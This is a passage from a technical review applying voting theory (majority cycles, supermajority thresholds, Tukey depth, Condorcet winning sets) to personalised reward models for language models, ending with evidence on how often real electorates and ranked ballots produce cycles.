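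A high enough threshold also prevents cycles. Suppose a rival needs the support of more than $1-D(c)$ of all users to replace the current response, where $c$ is some fixed point. If $y$ replaces $x$, its supporters all lie strictly on $y$'s side of the hyperplane midway between $x$ and $y$. A side that excludes $c$ can hold at most $1-D(c)$ of the users, so $c$ must also be on $y$'s side, which means $y$ is closer to $c$ than $x$ is. Every replacement brings the response closer to $c$, so it can never return to an earlier position. Exactly two-thirds of the users supported each step of the earlier path that left all three users worse off, so a rule requiring more than two-thirds would have blocked the first step.

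### Greenberg's threshold

If a developer knows nothing about where users are, the safe threshold depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that when the feasible set is compact and convex and preferences are continuous and convex, there is always an unbeaten response if a rival needs the support of more than $d/(d+1)$ of the users to win. No lower threshold guarantees this.

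With distance preferences, the first half follows from Helly's theorem. Given finitely many convex regions in $d$ dimensions, if every $d+1$ of them have a point in common, then all of them do. Consider the convex regions spanned by the ideal points of every group that contains more than $d/(d+1)$ of the users. Each group omits less than $1/(d+1)$ of the users, so any $d+1$ groups share at least one member, and by Helly's theorem some point $x$ lies in all the regions. If more than $d/(d+1)$ of users preferred a rival to $x$, their ideal points would all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through $x$, so the region they span would exclude $x$, which is a contradiction. Tvede and Crès apply the same test to votes among a company's shareholders in *Voting in Assemblies of Shareholders and Incomplete Markets*.

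If three users are at the corners of a triangle, then for every response there is a rival that two of them prefer, so the threshold in a plane can't be lower than two-thirds. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes the general case, with $d+1$ users at the corners of a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in $d$ dimensions. For any response inside the simplex, the nearest point on the face opposite one user is a rival that all the other users prefer.

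Each extra dimension allows one more user at a new corner, and a proposal still has to disappoint only one of them. That user is a smaller and smaller share of the population, so the threshold approaches unanimity. The same happens with rankings. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) reproduces an example in which six voters rank six options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Whichever option wins, five of the six voters prefer the same alternative. Distances in five dimensions can produce any rankings of six responses, including these, and Greenberg's threshold for five dimensions is also 5/6.

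A threshold this high gives small groups a veto. In 50 dimensions the threshold is about 98%, so about 2% of users could keep a response that everyone else wanted to replace. Crès and Ünver note that constitutions and corporate charters very rarely require more than 70%.

The majority threshold that guarantees stability depends on the dimension of the space the users span, which can be much smaller than the dimension of the whole preference space. With $K$ prototypes and a linear map, PAL's ideal points span at most $K-1$ dimensions, so a threshold of $(K-1)/K$ is always enough. For three prototypes, this threshold is two-thirds, however many coordinates the preference space has.

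If the developer has only a short list of drafts, the draft closest to a deep point $q$ has the same guarantee as $q$. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that at most $1-D(q)$ of users prefer any one other draft to it. This is because those users are strictly on the other draft's side of the hyperplane halfway between the two drafts, and $q$ is not. In a plane, the worst case is therefore still that two-thirds of users prefer another draft, provided $q$ is a deepest point.

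### Why 64% can be enough

Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) showed that a much lower threshold restores stability when users' attitudes are similar enough. Their later paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), weakened the conditions and identified the mean of the users' ideal points as a response that no other response can defeat at that threshold.

The limit of just under 64% holds in any number of dimensions if the density of ideal points $f$ is *log-concave*. This means that for any two points $a$ and $b$, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

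$$f(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b)\ \ge\ f(a)^{\lambda}f(b)^{1-\lambda}$$

For example, the density halfway between two points must be at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions satisfy this condition.

The proof uses a theorem of Prékopa and Borell, by which the same inequality holds for the shares of users in whole regions. Choose any direction $v$, and let $F(s)$ be the share of users with $v\cdot a_i\le s$. The theorem makes $\ln F$ concave, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the mean ideal point $\bar a$ is at least its average over all users. The values $F(v\cdot a_i)$ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives

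$$\ln F(v\cdot\bar a)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln F(v\cdot a_i)\big]=\int_0^1 \ln u\,du=-1$$

Every hyperplane through the mean therefore has at least $1/e$ of the users, about 36.8%, on each side, so no rival response can win more than about 63.2% of the vote against the mean.

The argument also works with powers in place of the logarithm. *Data depth and floating body* (Nagy, Schütt and Werner, 2018) states the result for a parameter $s$ greater than −1 and at most $1/d$. The density $f$ must be positive on a convex region, and $f^{\,s/(1-ds)}$ must be concave there if $s$ is positive and convex if $s$ is negative. The greatest depth is then at least $(1+s)^{-1/s}$. Log-concavity is the limiting case $s=0$. Negative values allow heavier tails but give weaker guarantees. For example, the opposing majority is at most 75% when $s=-\tfrac12$. The largest value, $s=1/d$, covers uniform distributions.

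| Dimensions | Any population | Uniform over a convex region | Log-concave density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The first column of percentages applies to the deepest response. On a line, this is the median, and no rival can win more than half the votes against it, whatever the density. In the other columns, the limits for two or more dimensions also apply to the mean, which is much easier to calculate than the deepest response.

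Without a condition on the density, a large majority can prefer another response to the mean. In the earlier example where one of five users wanted 5,000 words, the other four all preferred the median length to the mean.

Suppose a response can be replaced only if at least 64% of users prefer an alternative. In a normal population with a standard deviation of 3 in every direction, no alternative can reach 64% against a response within about 1.1 units of the centre. Whichever of those responses a developer happens to release first will stay.

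### Clusters that break the condition

A log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, because it would have to dip between them. An equal mixture of two normal clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, is log-concave only if their centres are at most 2 units apart. The distribution of the two equal camps from an earlier section isn't log-concave, but their midpoint is unbeaten, so a population can be stable without log-concavity.

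In the earlier population with three equal clusters, the largest majority against the central response is about 65%, which is above the Caplin–Nalebuff limit, and it approaches two-thirds as the clusters become tighter. With $d+1$ tight, equal clusters at the corners of a simplex, this majority approaches Greenberg's $d/(d+1)$. Ten such clusters, each around a different PAL prototype, would need a threshold of about 90%.

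The condition also fails when users form a ring around an empty centre or when the population's tails fall more slowly than exponentially. A developer who wants to rely on 64% therefore has to check the depth of the response directly.

### Estimating depth from learned ideal points

An auditor with access to the ideal points can start by sampling random directions. For each direction, the auditor projects the ideal points onto it and finds the share of users on each side of the response, counting ties on both sides. The smallest share across the sampled directions is the estimate. Each direction also gives an actual rival, which is a small step from the response towards the side with more users.

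The estimate is never lower than the true depth among those ideal points, and it is too high whenever the search misses the worst direction, so the method tends to make a response look more stable than it is. Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth*, studied the error for log-concave populations that vary equally in all directions. If the true depth is close to 1/2, a number of directions slightly more than linear in $d$ is enough, but for depths well away from both 0 and 1/2, the number needed grows exponentially with $d$.

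Suppose users have a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the response is 1 unit from the centre. Its true depth is 16%, so a rival can win 84% of the vote. But almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from the response to the centre. The smallest share among 1,000 random directions would typically be about 37%, and among a million, about 32%. After 1,000 directions, the auditor would report that no rival could win more than about 63%, well below the true 84%.

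Trying the direction towards the mean would reveal the 84% majority at once. An auditor should add directions like this one and those towards each cluster, then adjust the directions that give the largest majorities to look for larger ones.

Finding the exact depth takes far more work. As a hyperplane through the response turns, the count on each side changes only when the hyperplane crosses a user, and in general $d-1$ users fix such a hyperplane. With $n$ users there are roughly $n^{d-1}$ such combinations, and *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015) gives a running time of order $n^{d-1}\log n$ for the first general algorithms. For 1,000 users in ten dimensions, $n^{d-1}$ is $10^{27}$. Briend and colleagues note that even approximating the depth is NP-hard.

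The auditor can also find a lower bound on the depth of $x$. If $x$ lies in the convex hull of a group's ideal points, every hyperplane through $x$ either contains one of those points or has at least one on each side. The auditor divides the users into as many non-overlapping groups of this kind as possible, and the depth is at least the number of groups divided by the number of users. When nobody's ideal point is at $x$, the smallest such groups are opposed pairs, which guarantee a depth of 1/2 if they include every user.

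Having only a sample of users adds a further error to the audit. Briend and colleagues bound this error by a constant times $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, plus a term that depends on the confidence required. With $d = 50$ dimensions and $n = 500$ users, the square root is about 0.8, so the bound is too large to be useful. With a million users it is about 0.03. The bound does not account for errors in the learned ideal points.

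### Offering a small set of responses

A set of responses is a *Condorcet winning set* if no majority of users prefers any one response outside the set to every member of it. A winning set with one member is an unbeaten response. For users A, B and C, the favourites of A and B form a winning set of two, because neither A nor B prefers any other response to their own favourite.

In the population with three clusters, suppose the developer offers the centres of two clusters instead of the single central response. At most about 39% of users then prefer any given rival to both centres. If the developer offers all three centres, that maximum falls to about 17%.

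In *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024) recount a simple argument by Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, who introduced these sets. If there are no ties, some response beats at least half the others. We can put it in the set, discard everything it beats, and repeat with the rest until none remain. For a list of 1,000 responses, this produces a set of at most ten.

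Later work found bounds that don't depend on the length of the list. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that six responses are always enough, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, reduced this to five. Two can be too few, and Zilberstein and colleagues report that it is still unknown whether three or four always suffice. Their computer search showed that with at most eight responses to choose from, some three always form a winning set.

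Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a short proof of the bound of five in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*. They define a user's rank of a response as the chance that the user prefers it to one drawn at random from a given probability distribution over responses. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, they use a fixed-point theorem to show that some distribution exists under which, for each response, at most a fraction $1-t$ of users give it a rank above $t$.

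Draw $k$ responses from this distribution. A draw *covers* a user if everything the user likes better has a rank above $t$, which happens with probability at least $1-t$. On average, the $k$ draws leave at most $t^k$ of users uncovered, so some fixed set of $k$ responses does at least as well. A user who prefers an outside response to the whole set must either be uncovered or give that response a rank above $t$. The share of such users is therefore at most

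$$1-t+t^k$$

For $k=5$ and $t\approx0.67$, this is 46.5%, less than a majority. The proof uses random draws only to show that a suitable set exists, and the developer doesn't have to randomise over responses. The middle column below uses the best $t$ for each size. The last column comes from examples in which every set of that size faces an opposing share that is at least the figure shown, or arbitrarily close to it.

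| Responses offered | Limit from the proof | Worst known examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% |

These bounds hold for any rankings. When users judge by distance in a plane, de Azevedo and Hennebelle reduce the number of responses needed to four. They first choose four points so that every convex region with more than half the users contains at least one of these points. They then replace each point with the nearest available response. For any other response, the users who prefer it to all four replacements lie in a convex region that contains none of the original points, so they can't be a majority.

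Other measures of distance need different arguments. Under Manhattan distance, which adds the differences on each axis, Lassota and colleagues divide the plane into quadrants at the median of each coordinate. In each quadrant, the available response nearest the centre beats the others in that quadrant, so four responses are again enough. De Azevedo and Hennebelle show that three are enough if the available responses are exactly the users' ideal points.

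Most learned spaces are much more complex than a plane. Dozens of dimensions barely restrict how users can rank a short list, so the general bound of five responses may be the only one that applies. Typical cases may need fewer. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) cites a result that a winning pair exists with high probability when a large population ranks a fixed list completely at random, but users with shared tastes don't produce random rankings.

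### What selectable behaviours can and can't fix

Suppose an assistant lets each user choose among a few styles, such as terse, conversational and tutorial. If the styles form a winning set, no majority of users would prefer any one new style to all the existing ones. Adding another style to the set can't undo this, because it only gives each user more choice. With rankings from a personalised reward model, a developer can find such a set by having a computer check every combination. A list of 50 drafts, for example, has about 2.1 million sets of five.

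The guarantee gives minorities little protection. If 55% of users want terse answers and 45% want tutorials, the terse style alone is a winning set. To ensure that no more than 10% of users prefer the same missing style to every style offered, the developer may need so many options that the menu would be hard to use. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang show that some set of $k$ responses always keeps this share below about $4.91/k$, so 50 responses are always enough, while the worst known examples need at least 19.

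Users must also be able to find the style they prefer and switch to it. The developer still has to choose a default for users who never open the settings, and a menu can't replace a policy that has to be the same for everyone.

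## Do learned preference spaces meet the assumptions?

Learned preference spaces meet some of the assumptions, and which theorem applies depends on both what users want and how a developer builds the reward model. Some models with two prototypes always have a majority winner, whatever their users actually prefer. A space with dozens of dimensions can reproduce any rankings of a short list of responses, so a good fit doesn't show that preferences depend on distance. The chaos theorems also assume that every point is a possible response and that every ideal point is known exactly.

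### How well distance predicts choices

Blair and colleagues tested the ideal-point model on 11 datasets from surveys and online deliberations, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. The topics included abortion, campus protests, Brexit and how far chatbots should personalise their answers. Participants wrote their own views and then rated or voted on other statements.

For each topic, the method learns a linear map from an existing language model's text embeddings to a 20-dimensional space. A participant's ideal point is the mapped position of their own text, and the method predicts that they will prefer whichever of two statements is closer to that point. Blair and colleagues trained each map on some participants' votes and tested it on others'.

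They also built 875 hard tests by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version keeps the opinion but changes the wording, and the other keeps most of the wording but reverses the opinion. A model passes a test if it places the first version closer to the original than the second, so guessing would pass 50% of the tests. The table compares the distance model with three alternatives that each drop one of its assumptions.

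| How the model scores a statement | Real choices | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after a shared linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Inner product after a shared linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Distance, with separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Distance after a shared nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Original embedding, with no learned map | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Distance and inner product are practically tied on real choices, since results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs. Distance is clearly better only on the hard tests. That is some evidence for the ideal-point model, but neither test isolates the feature that matters most for voting theory, which is that a response can have too much of a quality for a user. A statement with the opposite opinion is on the wrong side of the participant, so a more direct test would offer two statements on the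 participant's own side, one of them more extreme than the participant.

Blair and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the advantage of distance. The distance formula includes a term that depends only on the statement, and this term may capture how good everyone thinks the statement is. If so, some of the improvement comes from judgments that participants share.

### What the number of dimensions shows

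Blair and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions up to 20, then levelled off. A single left–right line therefore loses information about people's preferences, and a developer can't assume that Black's theorem applies just because a topic seems to have two sides. But the result is an average over the 11 datasets, so one line may still be enough for some topics.

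The plateau also doesn't show that participants' ideal points spread out in all 20 dimensions. Some dimensions may describe ways that statements differ, such as clarity, where participants all want much the same thing. If the ideal points differed in only one coordinate, they would lie on a straight line and the median participant would decide every vote, even in a space with 20 dimensions. If they spread out in all 20, Greenberg's threshold for guaranteed stability would be 20/21, or about 95%.

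We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether there are majority cycles either. They measure how well the model predicts each participant's own choices, while a cycle depends on how different participants' rankings combine. A model that predicted every choice of the three users in the first section would reproduce their cycle, but a model could be just as accurate for three users who all agreed and so had no cycle.

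### Distance and inner product

An inner product can give the same rankings as distance, or it can describe users who always want more. Expanding the ideal-point reward shows when each happens:

$$-\lVert y-a_i\rVert^2 = 2\,a_i\cdot y-\lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect user $i$'s ranking. If all responses have the same norm $\lVert y\rVert$, the second term doesn't affect it either, and ranking by distance is the same as ranking by the inner product $a_i\cdot y$.

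When the responses' norms differ, distance and inner product can rank them differently. Suppose a user's vector $a_i$ is (1, 1), and the responses are at (1, 1) and (3, 3). By distance, the first response is ideal and the second is too extreme. By inner product, the second response scores 6 and the first scores 2, and a response at (30, 30) would score higher still. A step in the direction of $a_i$ always raises a linear reward of this kind, so the user's ideal point is never inside the feasible set, but on its edge, if it has one.

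A majority vote between $y$ and $y'$ then depends only on the direction from one to the other, since user $i$ prefers $y'$ exactly when $a_i\cdot(y'-y)$ is positive. If every point is feasible and a majority prefers moving in some direction, every response loses to the one a step further in that direction. If no direction has majority support, every response is unbeaten.

McKelvey's 1976 theorem doesn't cover linear rewards, but they can still produce cycles. Suppose three users' reward vectors point at 90°, 210° and 330°. Equal steps at 30°, 150° and 270° each increase the reward for two of the three users, and together they return the response to its starting point. If all the users want more of the same quality, majority votes move the response outwards for ever without a cycle.

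PAL-A uses squared distance, and PAL-B uses an inner product with response vectors of equal length, so each user has an ideal point in both models. In PAL-B, the direction of a user's vector determines how the user ranks responses, and its length affects only how consistent the user's predicted choices are.

A later implementation of PAL may not have true ideal points. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used PAL as a baseline in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They define its reward as the dot product of a mapped response and the user's "ideal point", but don't mention scaling the response vectors to equal length. Without that step, the "ideal point" would only set a direction, and responses further in that direction would always score higher. A developer therefore has to check the scoring formula rather than rely on parameter names.

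A developer can rewrite any linear reward on a bounded set of responses as a distance reward with one more dimension. If no response has a norm above $M$, the developer adds the coordinate $\sqrt{M^2-\lVert y\rVert^2}$ to each response and a zero to each user's vector. All responses then have norm $M$, so a response closer to a user's vector also has a higher inner product with it. But the responses now lie on a sphere, so a theorem that requires every point in the larger space to be feasible doesn't apply.

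### Two prototypes guarantee a majority winner

Chen and colleagues used two prototypes in their main PAL-B experiment on text summaries, and Ryan and colleagues also used two, in spaces with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. With two prototypes, a single weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 describes each user, and PAL-B's reward (with the sign chosen so that higher is better) is

$$r_i(y)=w_i\,r_1(y)+(1-w_i)\,r_2(y)$$

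where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two prototypes. The difference between the rewards of two responses is a linear function of $w_i$, so it changes sign at most once as $w_i$ goes from 0 to 1. As on a line, the user with the median weight is therefore always in the majority, if the number of users is odd and nobody is indifferent.

With two prototypes, a majority winner exists for every list of responses, however many dimensions the space has. A user's weight doesn't change with the prompt, so the same median user decides every vote on every subject. This follows from the choice of two prototypes, and it would be surprising to discover it in real people. If the real users had a majority cycle, the model would predict some of their choices wrongly because it can't represent cycles. With three prototypes, the users' weights lie in a triangle, and cycles become possible.

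The two-prototype experiment also used unusually simple preferences. Its dataset defined them by summary length, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL-B predicted about 92% of their choices. This shows that it can recover a one-dimensional disagreement from little data, but real disagreements may not be so simple.

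### When a spatial fit restricts nothing

With enough dimensions, points can be arranged to reproduce any set of rankings. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove this for $n$ users and $m$ responses when the number of dimensions is at least the smaller of $n$ and $m-1$. Users with identical rankings count as one. The paper credits the result for ordinary distance to Bogomolnaia and Laslier and for Manhattan distance to Chen and co-authors. It extends the result to all $p$-norms, which include both distances.

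One construction needs a dimension for each user. It puts user $i$ at distance $c$ from the origin along the $i$th axis. The $i$th coordinate of each response is minus its rank in that user's list, so a user's first choice has coordinate −1, their second −2, and so on. The squared distance from user $i$ to response $y$ is then

$$c^2+2c\,\text{rank}_i(y)+\lVert y\rVert^2$$

If $c$ is large enough, the middle term outweighs any differences in the last one, and every user is closest to their first choice, next closest to their second, and so on.

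The other construction puts the responses at the corners of a simplex, which needs one dimension fewer than there are responses. The hyperplanes halfway between pairs of responses all pass through the centre, where the cells for every possible ranking meet. Each user can then be placed just off the centre, in the cell for their own ranking.

In seven of the 11 datasets that Blair and colleagues used, 20 dimensions would be enough to reproduce any strict rankings, because three have at most ten statements and the other four have fewer than 20 participants. Fitting the rankings already in those datasets would therefore not be evidence of spatial structure. Accuracy on participants whose votes played no part in training is evidence, because the model can't place points freely. It has to position every text on a topic, including those participants' texts, with one linear map.

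Fitting rankings in a low-dimensional space is much harder. Zeitlin and Coupette cite a result by Thorburn and colleagues that almost no sets of rankings fit a space with far fewer dimensions than there are users and responses. They also cite a growing number of studies that find low-dimensional Euclidean spaces a poor fit even for political preferences, where the spatial model is most familiar.

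The freedom to place points also affects what the theorems imply. In the first construction, the users are at the corners of a simplex, so for every point in the space there is another that all but one of them prefer. This holds even if the users all have the same favourite among the actual responses and disagree only about the rest. The favourite then beats every other response unanimously, even though the space has no unbeaten point. The points that would beat it were created by the construction, and no response occupies them.

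### Which responses a model can produce

A language model can write only finitely many texts below any given length, and the learned map may place them in a thin or curved part of the space. If the responses lie on a straight line, Black's theorem applies however widely the users are scattered. Let $a_i'$ be the point on the line nearest to user $i$'s ideal point. For any response $y$ on the line, Pythagoras's theorem gives

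$$\lVert y-a_i\rVert^2=\lVert y-a_i'\rVert^2+\lVert a_i'-a_i\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every response on the line, so the user ranks those responses exactly as someone at $a_i'$ would. Users in a 20-dimensional preference space can therefore have a clear majority winner when they are choosing only how long an answer should be.

In a plane, PAL-B's responses lie on a circle, which has only one dimension but no ends, and majority preferences there can form a cycle. Suppose three users' vectors point at 90°, 210° and 330°, and responses lie at 100°, 220° and 340°. Of any two responses, each user prefers the one at the smaller angle from their own direction. The response at 220° then beats the one at 100°, the one at 340° beats the one at 220°, and the one at 100° beats the one at 340°, each by two votes to one. If all the users and responses were on an arc of less than half the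 circle, they could be laid out along a line and the cycle would be impossible.

Gaps in the feasible set weaken the chaos theorems more than the results about stability. If a response is unbeaten in the whole space and a model can produce it, it remains unbeaten when the model can't produce some of its rivals. A majority path to a distant response can fail if no text corresponds to one of its steps. Greenberg's guarantee needs a convex feasible set, a condition that may fail because there may be no coherent answer halfway between two opposed ones. But the earlier result about choosing the draft nearest to a deep point holds for any list of drafts.

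The embedding also determines which responses count as different. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Pooled choices favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each by two to one. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, the first and third responses become the same point, so the reward model must score them equally. If it keeps both features, all three responses are distinct, but no single reward function can fit the cycle.

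The paper shows that a single reward's excess prediction loss is the sum of two parts. One comes from differences that the embedding discards, and the other from pooled choices that no single reward can reproduce. In experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as embeddings became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A developer who minimises this loss may therefore choose an embedding that hides some cycles. This trade-off doesn't explain the plateau at 20 dimensions, because Blair and colleagues gave each participant a separate reward.

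### Errors in the ideal points

Developers often have to estimate ideal points from very little data. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median user supplied 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and 22 in the PRISM study. These figures already exclude users with fewer than five comparisons.

PAL predicted 57% to 61% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 54% to 57% on PRISM, depending on the underlying language model. With the same language models, a single reward model for all users predicted 68% to 69% on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM. The comparison puts PAL at a disadvantage, because the single reward model had more training data and PAL's language model stayed fixed during training. The benchmark also keeps only comparisons on which AI judges disagreed. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat such estimates as the users' true positions.

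Errors shrink the apparent size of a majority even when they are random. Suppose a share $p$ of users prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the model predicts each user's vote correctly with probability $q$, independently of which response the user prefers. The expected share of predicted votes for $y$ is

$$\tfrac12+(2q-1)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

With $q=0.776$, the average accuracy of the distance model, a true majority of 55% appears as 52.8% in the predictions. With $q=0.567$, PAL's accuracy in one of the Chatbot Arena tests, it appears as 50.7%. A developer would need a sample of about 400 users to distinguish this majority from a tie by two standard errors if predictions were perfect, about 1,300 with $q=0.776$, and about 22,000 with $q=0.567$.

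More users don't help if the errors favour one side. Suppose 55% of users prefer $y$, and the model predicts 70% of their votes correctly and 85% of the votes for $y'$. Its overall accuracy is about 77%, but it estimates support for $y$ at 45% and picks the wrong winner. This could happen if the supporters of $y$ wrote less about themselves. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify errors made by another of their models. It attributed about a fifth of them to participants' texts that revealed too little, and 73% in one dataset of short comments.

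Some measures of instability, including the radius of the yolk and the total dissatisfaction with a response, also depend on the distances themselves. Blair and colleagues mainly tested rankings and note that they haven't shown that absolute distances are calibrated. As a partial check, they compared participants' ratings of statements with each statement's similarity to the participant's own text in the learned space. The rank correlations were 0.63 and 0.72 in two surveys about abortion but only 0.33 in the survey about chatbots.

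Random errors in estimated ideal points can also make an unstable population look stable. In the earlier example with three equal clusters, each cluster had a standard deviation of 1, the yolk's radius was 1.33, and a rival could win about 65% of the vote against the central response. If the estimates add independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, the clusters blur together. The estimated radius falls to about 0.56 and the largest estimated majority to about 56%. An auditor relying on these estimates would conclude that a 64% rule protects the central response, even though about 65% of users would vote to replace it.

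## How often do real preferences form majority cycles?

Majority cycles are rare in elections. Surveys of 253 national elections showed only one cycle, which disappeared when researchers corrected the sample. A theorem about language models implies that cycles become almost certain once a list of responses is long enough. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that people rank the responses at random, whereas voters in elections have fairly orderly preferences and only a few options.

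### Random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved the theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In its simplest version, annotators rank all $n$ responses independently of one another, and all $n!$ rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three annotators, majority preferences contain a cycle with probability at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

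For an odd number of annotators, we can see why by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. The order within one group is independent of the order within another, and each group has the same fixed chance of forming a cycle. With three annotators, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings are cyclic, or 1 in 18. With $n$ responses, the chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore $(17/18)^{n/3}$, which is about 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. Cycles are more common than this calculation implies, because it ignores sets of three drawn from more than one group.

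Some responses are better than others, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. This is equivalent to giving each response an independent, exponentially distributed finishing time and ranking the earliest first. The rankings within separate groups of three responses are still independent, and the argument holds as long as the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

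A list can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner that beats every response in the cycle. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes improbable as the list length $n$ grows, but more slowly than a list without cycles does. With three annotators, the probability of a winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, and with a large fixed number it falls almost as fast as $1/n$. This happens even when one response is a clear favourite. If its weight is 20 and every other weight is 1, an annotator prefers it to any given rival about 95% of the time, but a long enough list will contain a rival that two of the three annotators like better.

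The theorem holds the number of annotators fixed while the list grows. If the list is fixed and the number of annotators grows, cycles disappear under the Luce model, provided the weights all differ, because the majority eventually ranks the responses by weight. The model also treats an annotator's opinions of different responses as independent, so their opinion of a paraphrase is as unpredictable as their opinion of an unrelated answer. Three annotators with single-peaked preferences on the same line would never produce a cycle, however many responses they ranked.

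### Rankings that come from positions in a space

For three responses and a very large population with random rankings, we can calculate the chance of a Condorcet winner exactly. One response's margins over its two rivals have a correlation of 1/3, so the probability that some response wins both contests is

$$3\Big(\frac14+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\Big)\approx 0.912$$

The other 8.8% of cases are cycles. (Liu and colleagues report about 6%, because they draw the population's shares of the six rankings uniformly instead of drawing each person's ranking.)

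Suppose instead that people judge by distance, and that the ideal points of $n$ users and the responses all come from one normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. In an infinite population the majority would always prefer the response closer to the centre, so there would be no cycles. In a finite sample, chance can reverse a vote that is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of a tie. All three votes in a cycle must be that close, so the second and third responses must both be at nearly the same distance from the centre as the first. Each of these two matches has a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the probability of a cycle is proportional to $1/n$. For large $n$ it is about $0.20/n$ in a plane and $0.29/n$ in a space with many dimensions.

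For a longer list, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is at most the chance that three responses form a majority cycle, multiplied by the number of possible groups of three. The table shows the approximate share of lists with a Condorcet winner. The last three columns are for 1,001 users.

| Responses | Random rankings, large population | Positions on a line | In a plane | In many dimensions |
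|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% | at least 99.8% | at least 99.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 100% | at least 97% | at least 96% |

Adding dimensions beyond the first makes little difference here, but how users are distributed matters far more. Suppose users form three tight, equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the list has one response for each cluster, placed slightly off its centre in a random direction. Each cluster then casts the deciding vote between the other two clusters' responses, and about 13% of such lists form a cycle, whether there are a thousand users or a billion.

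### National elections

Majority cycles seem to be very rare in real electorates. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Barbaro and Kurella converted respondents' ratings of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings.

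Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had no winner, but about 74% of random resamples of its survey still gave a consistent majority ranking. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle appeared in none of the 10,000 resamples.

They also looked for cycles below the winner. Of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates across all the elections, only five formed a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 700.

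Black's theorem can't be the whole explanation. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions to describe the ratings in 49% of the elections, and two in another 34%. Their explanation is that preferences are approximately ideological, meaning that of any three parties, voters rarely rank the middle one last. Some voters do, but too few to create a cycle.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows how robust the absence of a cycle can be. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 votes, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only 50 respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only order that favours both reversals. A new sample is very unlikely to add enough of these voters without also adding others who cancel them out.

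One weakness of the method is that it treats a party that a respondent didn't rate as that respondent's last choice, although filling the gaps with median ratings made no material difference. Another is that ratings allow ties. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, in which every election had an unbeaten party but most had no strict Condorcet winner.

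### Ranked ballots

Ranked ballots record voters' orders directly. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections:

| Collection | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections, mostly for public office | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | about 26% |

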